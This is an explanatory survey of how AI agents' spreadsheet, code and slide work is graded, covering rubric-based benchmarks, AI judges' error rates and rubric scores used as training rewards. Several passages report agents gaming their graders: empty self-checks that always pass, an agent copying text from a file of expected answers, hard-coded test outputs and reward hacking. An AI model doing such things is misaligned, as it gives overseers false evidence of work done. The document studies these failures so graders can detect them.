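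A correct number can also come from a wrong formula. Yen and colleagues describe an agent that had to add up four quarters of results at a time but chose the wrong range. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answers still came out as expected. A grader has to read the formula to catch this.

Two graders might disagree about whether a workbook is "clear", so a rubric replaces such words with things they can check. In MBABench-2.0, for example, every assumption needs a unit and a descriptive label, and "Rate 1" doesn't count as descriptive. A formula with functions nested more than about three deep should usually become several steps. A complicated formula needs a note explaining why the analyst chose that method, so "calculates margin" isn't enough.

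### A separate rubric for each task

Experienced investment bankers wrote a new rubric for each of the 100 tasks in BankerToolBench (Lau et al.). The rubrics average 150 criteria and cover technical correctness, presentation, following instructions, transparency, internal consistency, and risk and compliance. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical).

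The bankers who wrote the rubrics had at least two years' experience and had to pass an assessment and complete training before contributing. Several bankers had to agree on each rubric. They also reviewed every critical criterion to confirm that failing it would make the work unfit to send to a client.

A rubric for a single task can be very specific, but when it has many criteria, each mistake has little effect on the score. Suppose a rubric has 150 criteria with an average weight of 4, or 600 points in total. A deliverable that fails one critical criterion then loses less than 2% of the points. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that a deliverable scoring above 95 may still not be ready for a client, so they also count how many deliverables meet every critical criterion.

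Poeltl and colleagues object that separate rubrics for each task repeat the same basic demands and word them inconsistently. The grader is also hard to check because BankerToolBench has about 15,000 criteria, far too many for experts to test the grader on each one.

### One list for every task

Yen and colleagues had already used a shared rubric in the first MBABench, with criteria for accuracy, formulas and format. Its tasks came from financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one task, the agent models the purchase of a fictional company called Macrohard and calculates the investor's return over ten years. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with those built on GPT-5.6 Sol close behind. Scores fell sharply once a task needed more than a few linked calculations. Because of copyright, only 38 of the 202 tasks are public.

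MBABench-2.0 has a much longer list of 129 criteria. Of these, 93 apply to every workbook. The other 36, such as a rule about partial years or one about circular formulas, apply only where relevant. Before grading begins, each task's author selects which of the 36 apply, so each task has between 105 and 126 criteria. Fixed rules can check 20 of the 129, including whether the file has hidden sheets, and an AI judge grades the rest.

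| Category | Criteria | Share of score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 19% | Are all the final answers right? |
| Structure | 27 | 14% | Does each year's closing debt become the next year's opening debt? |
| Error checks | 14 | 13% | Does one flag on the summary show whether any check has failed? |
| Formulas | 10 | 12% | Is the formula the same all the way along a row? |
| Formatting | 36 | 9.5% | Are typed inputs in blue? |
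| Potential dangers | 9 | 8% | Does the model still work if revenue halves? |
| Assumptions | 7 | 7% | Does each assumption appear in only one place? |
| Flexibility | 5 | 6.5% | Can a user extend the timeline without rebuilding the model? |
| Four smaller categories | 18 | 11% | Does a guide explain how to use the model? |

The experts first gave each category a share of the score, then divided that share among its criteria using four levels of importance, weighted 12, 5, 2 and 1. Accuracy, for example, gets 19% of the score and has one criterion weighted 12 and two weighted 5, so getting all the final answers right is worth 19% × 12/22, or 10.36% of the total. The 36 formatting criteria average about 0.26% each. Setting the category shares first prevents a category from dominating the score just because it has many small criteria.

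A shared list of criteria also lets researchers test the AI judge on each one separately. But the list can't include facts about a particular company, so MBABench-2.0 checks those with a list of questions in each task.

### House standards

Published guides to financial modelling agree on principles but leave many conventions open, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers. MBABench-2.0 settles these conventions by giving every agent a short document of house standards, written like a firm's internal guide. The agents don't see the rubric itself.

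The document sets one right answer for each convention, so an agent doesn't lose marks for a reasonable choice that the grader dislikes. It could also settle some disputes about definitions. For example, in the Procter & Gamble task in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the agent would have known which ratio to calculate if it had been given a written rule on whether short-term borrowing counts as debt.

House standards also make the benchmark a test of whether an agent follows written conventions, rather than whether it would choose good ones by itself. That suits a firm that already has a guide, but the results are less relevant to users who just type a request.

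### Models built from scratch

Finance experts wrote all 101 tasks for MBABench-2.0. The tasks cover 16 types of financial model, from company valuations and debt schedules to retirement savings. About half are in the two hardest groups, and the longest would take a modeller with three years' experience an estimated 33 hours. The whole project, including the rubric and the judge, took about 2,095 person-hours.

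The agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and sometimes extra data, and has to design everything else. It also gets a questions tab with blank answer cells. The grader can find the answers in those cells, so the agent can calculate the share price on any sheet, as long as the answer cell links to it.

A workbook fails the accuracy criterion if any of these answers is wrong, missing or hardcoded. The grader ignores differences in format, such as 0.05 instead of 5%, but never accepts thousands in place of millions. The questions cover a random sample of each model's main results, so an agent can't get them all right by building only part of the model.

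### A ten-year model in daily steps

In the task DayMonthYear, the agent builds a three-statement model that covers every day for ten years, or 3,653 days. It then values the company and answers 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that a person would need about nine hours. None of the calculations is especially advanced, but there are many places to go wrong:

- **Months of different lengths.** A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the yearly $36,500 by 12 gets $3,041.67 for both.
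- **Weekends.** Some costs have a daily average but fall only on weekdays. For an average of $100, the model must charge $140 on each weekday to reach $700 a week. Charging $100 gives only $500.
- **The valuation date.** Excel's `NPV` function gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task asks for its value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At a discount rate of 8.5%, the later value would be about 4.6% higher.
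- **A circular calculation.** The discount rate depends on the value of the company's shares, which in turn depends on the discount rate. An agent might guess $60 million for the shares, calculate $80 million and stop. It should instead put $80 million back into the calculation and repeat until the two figures agree.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Kimi K3 avoided the task's full size by building a monthly model. Seven agents gave the same wrong answer to one question, reporting the balance of the owners' paid-in capital (933.6 million) instead of the cash movement (26.4 million). Poeltl and colleagues count this as misreading, but since seven agents made the same mistake, the question's wording may have contributed to the error.

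Even the workbook with 130 correct answers failed the task. The agent entered the dates and the ten-year horizon as fixed values, so nobody could extend the model without editing it by hand, and it broke when important inputs changed a lot. These faults violate two of the 12 criteria in the highest group, and a workbook can violate only one and still pass. Eleven of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness had the same problem with dates.

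This verdict would be harsh for a client who needed only one valuation on one date. But a firm that has paid for a daily ten-year model will probably want to update it, and would first have to rebuild part of the timeline.

### Results and causes of wrong numbers

The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, and many of the weaker agents passed none. But on tasks of medium difficulty or above, the most accurate agent got every answer right 59% of the time, falling to 45% on the hardest group. Many workbooks with correct numbers must therefore have failed on other criteria.

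Poeltl and colleagues also sorted every workbook with a wrong answer by its main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line sat unused |
| Delivery and technical problems | 15% | Leaving all the answer cells blank |
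| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers rise above 100% |

Stronger models improve mainly by making fewer construction errors. For agents built on Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of the inaccurate workbooks, compared with 52% for the other agents. In these cases the agent has properly built the wrong spreadsheet model, which a reviewer may find harder to spot than a blank cell or an error message.

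Poeltl and colleagues don't report how many tasks people would pass, arguing that any figure would depend on the modellers' experience, the time allowed and whether a colleague reviewed the work first. METR similarly warns that the agents in its study of code reviews had one attempt, while programmers usually revise their work after feedback.

These are fair points, but without a human result we can't tell from the 16% how far agents are behind professionals. The experts' own solutions can't serve as that result, because they were written only to calculate the answers and may lack the required notes and formatting. Poeltl and colleagues did confirm that each criterion the AI judge marks is met by at least one expert solution, edited where necessary. This shows that each criterion is reasonable by itself, but not that an analyst would normally meet nearly all of them in one workbook.

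### Rubrics written by language models

Writing rubrics takes so much expert time that researchers have tried to automate it. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for standards in finished professional work, collecting 1,723 public documents from 57 occupations in China's financial industry. For each occupation, a language model listed the qualities of at least 20 documents, kept those found in 60% or more of them, and turned these into criteria. Investment banks' reports on shares, for example, always discuss risks, even if the request doesn't mention them.

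The researchers then checked whether the rubrics covered the standards in a separate set of documents. For occupations whose documents are common online, the rubrics covered 90.7% of the standards. Rubrics from a model that saw only the task covered 89.2%, so seeing documents hardly helped. For occupations with specialized formats, such as regulatory filings, coverage was 99.1%, compared with 78.0% when the model saw only the task.

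These figures don't measure agreement with experts. FinProBench reports a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, but this measures agreement among four AI judges. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no practitioners independently graded the work. Their method also picks out common features, which aren't always good ones. If most reports contain a vague paragraph about risk, the rubric may reward including one.

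Even professionals' own documents lost about a quarter of the marks on rubrics built from similar documents, averaging 73.7 out of 100. Three AI agents averaged about 70, but with only 20 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) keeps experts more closely involved. Experts write general guidance once, and AI agents apply it to each new research question. GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected answers and drafts a rubric, then Claude Opus 5 reopens every source and repeats every calculation. Ordinary code rejects any rubric that breaks the rules, and a person steps in when the agents can't produce an acceptable one.

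This system has a direct comparison with experts. Lee and colleagues took eight AI models' answers to each of 50 questions from a benchmark called BigFinanceBench, and scored them with both the generated rubric and the expert's. Three measures show how close the two were:

- The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.616, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, the two rubrics agreed on which of two answers was better about 81% of the time.
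- The scores differed by 19 points out of 100 on average.
- The generated rubrics contained 60.8% of the experts' criteria with the same expected value. A model that wrote the rubric in a single step managed 32.5%.

The last figure was 40.7% on a second benchmark and 80.8% on a third. Some of the disagreement came from confirmed errors in the experts' rubrics. Three in-house analysts compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which were generated, and each preferred the generated ones overall.

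Agreement on 81% of pairs helps tell a strong agent from a weak one, but a 19-point difference is too large for a fixed pass mark because many answers would pass under one rubric and fail under the other. These results also come from research questions, so they don't show that a model can write a good rubric for a workbook's layout.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Coding benchmarks have also started to grade more than correct results. METR (2025) scored agents' work on 18 issues from two software projects, both with the original programmers' tests and by hand against a rubric. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, then built the FrontierCode benchmark around a maintainer's usual question of whether to merge the change.

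*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided their grading criteria into blocking criteria and less serious ones, such as style. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, because a maintainer would refuse to merge it. If the change passes them all, its score is the weighted share of criteria of both kinds that it meets.

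Several of the checks have a close equivalent for spreadsheets.

| Check in FrontierCode | How it works | Spreadsheet equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Run tests on the finished code | Compare the answers with a reference |
| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the tests to the agent's choice of names | Find the share price wherever the agent put it |
| Reversed tests | The agent's own tests must fail on the original faulty code | Plant an error and see whether the workbook's checks notice |
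| Scope | Limit which files and how many lines the agent may change | Confirm that cells outside the task keep their values |
| Review by a language model | Judge the change against a written standard | Judge the workbook against a rubric |

The adapted tests address the overly narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

One published task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is currently the same as if it had used the new function throughout, but if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place. The maintainer made avoiding this mistake a blocking criterion. A hard-coded value in a workbook causes a similar problem, because it can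 be correct now but won't update when the inputs change.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes a stricter version with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, which cover work an agent should know to do without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program, the agent should also fix the same bug elsewhere.

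Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in Cognition's comparison, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version therefore separates models more clearly, though the larger tasks may explain this as much as the stricter grading.

### Form over substance

One objection to checklists is that they reward work for looking professional, and MBABench-2.0 provides some evidence for this. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score about 50 out of 100, because so many criteria concern structure and format. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting, although no agent passes more than 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

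Agents also add features that look right but do nothing. The rubric requires the workbook to check its own results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In dozens of workbooks by several agents, the main flag could show "OK" even when some checks were broken. Grok 4.6's flag counted the cells that contained "FAIL", so it missed cells with an error message. A grader who only confirmed that the checks existed would have given full marks.

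Rubrics can make correct results a condition of success, as FrontierCode does with its blocking criteria and MBABench-2.0 does with its pass rule. FinAutoRubric reserves more than half of the points for what the question asked for. In a rubric about the retailer QVC, two requested debt ratios originally held exactly half of the points, and the reviewing model raised their share to 60%. Such rules prevent neat formatting from making up for wrong numbers, so the pass rate on MBABench-2.0 is a better guide than the average score.

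A condition of this kind doesn't expose a useless check in a workbook whose answers are correct. To find one, the grader has to test the check itself. FrontierCode's reversed tests do this for software, and a spreadsheet grader could plant an error and see whether the check flags it. MBABench-2.0 already has a criterion that the financial model must still work with extreme inputs, such as an asset life three times as long.

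Rubric writers can also check a rubric for loopholes before using it. In FrontierCode, each task's author pretends to be a lazy programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution. The author then writes a good solution that differs from the reference, to check that the rubric accepts it. Lu, Pan and colleagues also have Devin search for new ways to cheat. The bankers' and modellers' rubrics would benefit from these checks, since a long list of criteria can have gaps that its author doesn't notice.

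Some of the presentation is also useful in itself. Blue text shows a manager which cells are safe to change, and labelling an assumption means the manager doesn't have to ask what it is. Other criteria are closer to convention, such as leaving the cursor in cell A1 on every sheet, which accounts for only about 0.1% of the score.

The objection is strongest where the work depends on judgement. A rubric can require the agent to cite a source for the discount rate and compare the valuation with similar companies, but the agent can do both and still choose a poor rate or the wrong companies. Even with a longer checklist, the grader needs enough expertise to judge those choices.

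Publishing a rubric makes it easier to satisfy without doing better work. Poeltl and colleagues hide the rubric from agents during the test, but they have released it in full with the tasks and solutions, which means developers could train future models to meet its criteria. Cognition keeps its tasks private to avoid this, but outsiders therefore can't inspect them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

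## Using AI judges to apply the rubrics

BankerToolBench has about 15,000 criteria, and Lau and colleagues ran nine models on it three times each. Judging each run on every criterion takes roughly 400,000 verdicts, far too many for bankers to give by hand, so an AI judge gives them for about 50 cents per task.

An AI judge that sees only the numbers displayed in a spreadsheet can't determine whether formulas produced them. Judges for office files therefore get tools for inspecting the files, often the same tools as the agent they grade.

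### From a criterion to a verdict

Kundurthy and colleagues have published the full instructions for BlueFin's judge. It receives the agent's workbook, the criteria and the 20 spreadsheet tools that the agent had. Suppose one criterion requires the valuation sheet to take its discount rate from the sheet that calculates it. The judge would:

1. list the sheets and read the part of the valuation sheet that holds the assumptions
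2. read both the value and the formula in the discount rate cell, to rule out a hard-coded value
3. follow the formula to see whether it leads to the right cell on the other sheet
4. mark the criterion as met or not met, with one to three sentences of evidence that name the cells it inspected

The judge can also run Python code, for instance to search every cell for error messages. It must mark each criterion as met or not met. If it can't find a sheet or cell that the criterion mentions, it marks the criterion as not met.

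The evidence lets a person check a disputed verdict. One BankerToolBench criterion required a merger model to calculate the first year's cost savings as 75% of $40 million, or $30 million before tax. The judge failed GPT-5.4's workbook for showing the savings after tax, which a banker can confirm by opening one sheet.

BankerToolBench's judge, Gandalf, works in the same environment as the agent, has the same data tools, and receives a guide to banking conventions. According to the project's page, *Gandalf the Grader*, it marks the final state of that environment, including the agent's files and written reply. Lau and colleagues argue that simpler judges can't check formulas because they receive a text version of the workbook that keeps only the formulas' results.

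The judge for MBABench-2.0 starts from a text version too, but it can read any range of the original file. It also receives the expert's solution and a list of the workbook's formatting settings. Unlike BlueFin's judge, it doesn't change any inputs, so it has to work out from the formulas whether a model would still work with extreme inputs. This is probably less reliable than testing those inputs directly, especially for a large model with circular calculations.

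### How closely the judges match experts

A judge can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm if it fails a criterion that the workbook meets, and it misses a fault if it passes a criterion that the workbook doesn't meet. (The term "false positive" means a false alarm in the MBABench-2.0 paper and a missed fault in the BankerToolBench paper.)

To test Gandalf, two experienced bankers separately marked 1,356 criteria on deliverables from 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf's verdicts matched the resulting consensus on 88.2% of the criteria.

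Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The published error rates imply that the consensus passed about 57% of the criteria and Gandalf about 61%. Two graders who gave out passes at random at those rates would agree about 51.6% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.882 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) ≈ 0.76

The two bankers agreed with each other on only 84.6% of the criteria (a kappa of 0.69), and Lau and colleagues conclude that Gandalf is about as reliable as a trained person. The comparison slightly favors Gandalf, because it measures the judge against a corrected consensus but each banker against the other, who could also be wrong. The two bankers agreed with the consensus on 90.9% and 85.8% of the criteria. Gandalf falls between them, so the conclusion seems fair, at least for these 13 tasks.

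Gandalf is lenient, though. It missed 18.6% of the faults and raised false alarms on 6.7% of the criteria that the work met. Per 100 criteria, that is about eight undeserved passes and four undeserved fails. It missed no faults in risk and compliance, but that category had only 11 criteria. Among the larger categories, it missed the smallest share of faults in technical correctness (13.2%) and the largest in instruction following (39.6%).

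BlueFin's figures are easy to misread. The abstract puts an alpha of 0.826 next to the judge's own score, as if both described the judge. In fact, the alpha measures how well the human experts agreed with one another on 384 criteria. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of graders:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 0.826 means that the experts disagreed about 17% as often as they would have by chance.

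The judge scored a macro-F1 of 0.839. An F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of the truly met criteria that it finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a judge can't do well by passing everything. Kundurthy and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because it scored highest of three models on this comparison. The other two scored 0.803 and 0.805. Choosing the judge this way may make its result slightly optimistic.

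Poeltl and colleagues tested the MBABench-2.0 judge on a pair of workbooks for each of its 109 criteria. One workbook met the criterion, and the other was a copy in which the task's author had planted a violation. They ran the judge three times on each workbook, asking only about that criterion. It raised a false alarm in one of 327 verdicts on the workbooks that met the criterion, and missed the planted violation in 11 of 327 verdicts (3.4%) on the copies. They had adjusted the judge after early runs of this test, so its error rates on other workbooks are probably higher.

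In the second stage, experts marked 12 real workbooks made by four agents, giving 1,152 verdicts to compare. The judge was right on 96.4% of them and wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that the workbooks met. It missed 11.1% of the violations, over three times the rate in the first stage. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, and this time the judge had to check about 96 criteria per workbook in a single conversation.

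| | Gandalf | BlueFin's judge | MBABench-2.0's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Criteria marked by experts | 1,356 | 384 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 88.2% | Not given | 96.4% |
| False alarms | 6.7% | Not given | 1.8% |
| Missed faults | 18.6% | Not given | 11.1% |
| Kappa | 0.76 | Not given | about 0.88 |
| Macro-F1 | about 0.88 | 0.839 | about 0.94 |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published error rates. They show that accuracy alone exaggerates the gap between Gandalf and the MBABench-2.0 judge. The 12 MBABench-2.0 workbooks met about 81% of their criteria, so a judge that passed every criterion would have been about 81% accurate. On the BankerToolBench sample, the same judge would have been 57% accurate.

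The MBABench-2.0 judge still scores higher on kappa and macro-F1. One likely reason is that its criteria are the same for every task, so the researchers could find the ones it misread and add explanatory notes. The house standards also settle some conventions that bankers might otherwise disagree about. But both samples come from about a dozen tasks or workbooks, and a judge that misunderstands one workbook can get many of that workbook's criteria wrong, so the results are less certain than the number of verdicts suggests.

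### What a 1.8% false alarm rate does to a pass rule

A false alarm rate of 1.82% sounds negligible, but the judge has up to 109 chances to make this mistake on each workbook. If its errors are independent, the chance that a flawless workbook gets through without a false alarm is

0.9818^109 ≈ 13.5%

A rule that required every criterion to be met would therefore fail a perfect workbook about six times out of seven. MBABench-2.0 avoids this by allowing a few violations at each level of importance. For a level with n judged criteria, k allowed violations and a false alarm rate f, the chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit is

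P = Σ C(n, j) × f^j × (1 − f)^(n − j), added up for j = 0 to k

The highest level has 11 judged criteria and allows one violation. The chance of no false alarm is 81.7% and the chance of exactly one is 16.7%, so the chance of at most one is 98.4%.

| Importance | Judged criteria | Violations allowed | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| High | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
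| Medium | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Low | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

A perfect workbook has to stay within all four limits, and multiplying the four chances gives 94.6%.

The drawback is that faulty workbooks can pass too. A workbook with correct answers can have eight real violations, spread across the four levels, and still pass even if the judge finds every one. The judge also misses some violations. A workbook with two violations at the highest level should fail, but the judge will catch both only 79% of the time (0.889²). In most of the other cases, the workbook passes on that level.

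For these reasons, Poeltl and colleagues describe the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks. That is reasonable if an acceptable workbook has no faults at all. If one fault at the highest level is tolerable, the pass rate can also be too low. A workbook with one such fault would fail if there were a false alarm on any of the ten other criteria at that level, and the chance of at least one is 17%.

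False alarms matter more under rules that allow no failed criteria, such as Lau and colleagues' test of whether a deliverable meets every critical criterion. If a rubric had 20 critical criteria and Gandalf wrongly failed them at its average false-alarm rate, a perfect deliverable would pass only about 25% of the time.

Average scores are much less sensitive to the judge's errors. Lau and colleagues simulated their leaderboard 500 times with extra errors at Gandalf's measured rates. GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.2 second every time, and only the third to fifth places changed. But they used the same error rates for every model, so the simulation couldn't show what would happen if the judge favoured one of them.

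### Repeated grading

An AI judge can give the same file different scores. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the data company Scale AI gave its own judge three identical copies of one deliverable, the judge scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175. A coded check gave all three copies the same score.

MBABench-2.0's judge is more consistent. Poeltl and colleagues had it mark 90 workbooks three times each, and its scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100. Two runs gave different pass verdicts in only 1.5% of cases, but most workbooks fail, and two runs can easily agree on a clear failure.

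Much of the variation seems random, so a majority vote should help. In the test with planted violations, the judge got 207 of the 218 workbooks right in all three runs and another 10 right in two of the three. A majority vote would have made only one mistake. Lee and colleagues use a vote for FinAutoRubric, with three judges from different companies.

Voting can be expensive. Kundurthy and colleagues spent $5,740 on judging and $14,518 on running the agents, so three judges per workbook would have cost more than the agents did. For the two cheapest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, the judge already cost more than the agent.

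### Stricter judges and self-preference

A more expensive judge isn't always much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 89.5% accurate on the BankerToolBench sample, barely ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and cost more than five times as much. Gemini 3 Pro cost four times as much as Flash and was slightly less accurate.

Stronger judges may be stricter, though. Poeltl and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 mark 303 workbooks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already marked. In 60% of the disagreements, Fable reported a violation and Sol did not, and Fable's scores were 1.9 points lower on average. Fable may have caught faults that Sol missed, but without experts' verdicts on the disputed criteria, some of the extra violations could be false alarms. Either way, anyone who upgrades a benchmark's judge has to mark the old workbooks again, or newer agents will look worse than they are compared with older ones.

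A judge might also prefer work from its own model family, perhaps because it shares the agent's habits and mistakes. The 303 workbooks can be used to test this, because one of the three agents used Claude Fable 5.1 and another used GPT-6 Astra. Astra's agent led by 11.28 points under the GPT judge and by 11.58 under the Claude judge. If each judge had favoured its own family, the lead should have been smaller under the Claude judge. It was 0.3 points larger, a difference well within the margin of error, so there was no sign of self-preference in this test.

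This result covers one pair of agents with a large gap between them. On BlueFin, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only 0.4 points with a GPT model as the judge, so even a slight bias toward GPT models could have decided the order.

### Rubric scores as training rewards

AI companies can also use a judge to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, or reward. The reward can come from unit tests for code, or from a judge's rubric scores for a workbook or memo.

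Lau and colleagues tried this with two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and 32B. They collected 16 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, trained on 80 tasks and kept 20 for evaluation. The only reward was the rubric score. More than half of the attempts scored zero, so the models had few successes to learn from. They trained the models with Dr. GRPO, which compares the attempts at a task with one another, and DPO, which contrasts the best with the worst.

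| Model | Before training | After Dr. GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3% | 12% | 14% |

The trained models used their tools more often. Lau and colleagues read the models' attempts and saw no signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the work properly. They say they can't rule it out, because Gandalf passes some criteria that the work doesn't meet.

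The experiment was a weak test of this risk because the models learned from a fixed set of attempts, so they couldn't find a trick during training and then refine it. The evaluation scores also come from rubrics, so a model that had learned what the judge rewards would score higher even if its work were no better. Having bankers mark a sample of work from before and after training would show whether the work itself had improved.

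### How much error training can tolerate

Lau and colleagues also argue that Gandalf is accurate enough for training because its accuracy exceeds about 85%. They cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, in which Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each group of attempts had a fixed probability of having all its results reversed.

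Qwen3 8B reached an average reward of 0.890 with correct results. It stayed within one percentage point of that with 20% of the groups reversed, and lost about two points with 30% reversed. Performance dropped substantially at 40% and above.

Training can still work despite this because it compares attempts with one another. If the ranking is reversed in 20% of the groups, the better attempts get the credit 80% of the time and the worse ones 20%. The average update still favors the better attempts, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal strength. If half the groups are reversed, the correct and incorrect updates cancel out.

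Plesner and colleagues say that these results don't establish a general threshold. The margin of error at 20% allows for a loss of almost three points. The type of error also matters. When they reversed 10% of the results for single attempts or single tests, the model's best reward fell to about 0.86, compared with 0.89 when they reversed whole groups.

The biggest difference from a real judge's errors is that these were random and changed every time a problem came up, so a model couldn't predict them and learn to exploit them. A judge that always accepts a professional-looking check, even one that tests nothing, rewards the model every time it writes an empty check.

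Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. Training reached a peak reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 with real tests. The untrained model scored 0.487, so training with the smaller judge produced just over half the gain of training with real tests. Each result comes from a single run, but the choice of judge can clearly matter a great deal.

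### Gaming judges and gaming tests

Coding agents can game unit tests. An agent that knows a test expects 105 can write code that returns 105 without calculating anything. SWE-bench's hidden tests make this harder.

Office agents use similar tricks. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to write two financial risk reports, found the file with the expected answers and copied its text into its own reports, which passed. They also report that some graders gave full marks to an unstructured list of numbers because it contained the right ones, and that blank templates or unedited original files could score over 80%. They don't say how often agents did any of this.

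MBABench-2.0 reduces the credit that unedited files can earn. Nine of its criteria are easy to meet by keeping what the input workbook already contains, so Poeltl and colleagues cut the weight of those criteria by 65%.

Most of these tricks exploit a weak criterion or a badly protected file and would fool a coded check as easily as a judge. But a judge can also be misled by text the agent writes. A note that says "reconciled to the annual report" might persuade a judge that doesn't open the report, but it wouldn't affect a unit test. None of Shi and colleagues' examples involves an agent persuading a judge like this, but they did find that judges give credit for things they haven't seen. One judge marked the criteria about a memo's charts as met even though it couldn't see the charts.

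Coded checks can also miss serious errors. Scale AI had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, Shi and colleagues then corrupted the most important number in the deliverable. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. The score didn't change in 25 cases, and in the other 13 it fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because the wrong number was one item among many.

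They recommend testing any grader on planted errors of this kind before using it, and failing the whole deliverable if its main figure is wrong. They also suggest using code for items with an exact answer, such as counts, and a judge for the rest, as MBABench-2.0 already does.

Rubrics and tests can also complement each other in software. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports that rubric scores for code repairs were consistent with the hidden tests and flagged problems the tests missed.

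Judges and tests can't detect a copied answer from the finished file alone, because an exact copy looks the same as correct work. BlueFin's judge, for example, receives only the final workbook. To catch copying like that of the agent that copied its risk reports, someone has to read the log of the agent's actions. The alternative is to prevent it by keeping the answer file out of the agent's reach.

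## Grading slide decks, charts and documents

A slide deck has no formulas to recalculate, so a grader needs other ways to judge it. Suppose a manager asks for a slide with a column chart of revenue, which rose from $100 million to $105 million. A grader can ask three separate questions about the result:

- **Does it obey the instruction?** The slide needs a column chart of revenue.
- **Are the numbers right?** The two columns must match the accounts.
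- **Does it persuade?** The audience should see the point and have good reason to believe it.

If the agent starts the chart's axis at $95 million, the second column is twice as tall as the first. The slide follows the instruction and its numbers are right, but the chart makes 5% growth look like 100%.

### The file and the picture

Scripts usually grade a deck by reading its file, while vision models, which are language models that accept images, grade it from a picture of each finished slide.

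| Fault | In the file | In the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Image rotated by the wrong angle | Exact angle | Visible if large |
| Missing animation or link | Listed | Invisible |
| Wrong brand colour | Exact colour code | Usually visible |
| Chart pasted in as an image | Obvious | Looks like a real chart |
| Text spilling out of its box | Hard to tell | Visible |
| Arrow pointing at the wrong part of a photograph | Hard to tell | Visible |

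One rubric in BankerToolBench required a bank's standard blue, but the agent used Netflix's red. A script could have caught this by checking the colour code, E50914.

Graders often need both the file and a picture of the slide. *PPT-Eval* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must add a text box explaining the word "prostomium" and place it above that word on a diagram in a slide about earthworms. A script can use the file to confirm that slide 4 has a new text box, read its text and coordinates, and check that no other slide changed. But if the label is part of an image, the file doesn't record where the word is. The picture showed that the agent had put the box in the lower centre of the slide, while the diagram was on the left. The grader still needs the file to detect changes the picture can't show, such as a deleted animation.

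### Partial credit in PPT-Eval

PPT-Eval has 120 tasks based on 12 public PowerPoint files. An AI agent proposed 471 tasks, and six people chose and reworded the final set. Each task has its own rubric. The checks in it are short programs that read the file, call a language model or send the slide to a vision model.

The rubric divides the checks into critical ones, which cover the request itself, and non-critical ones, which cover things like style and unnecessary changes. If C is the average score on the critical checks and N the average on the others, then

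score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

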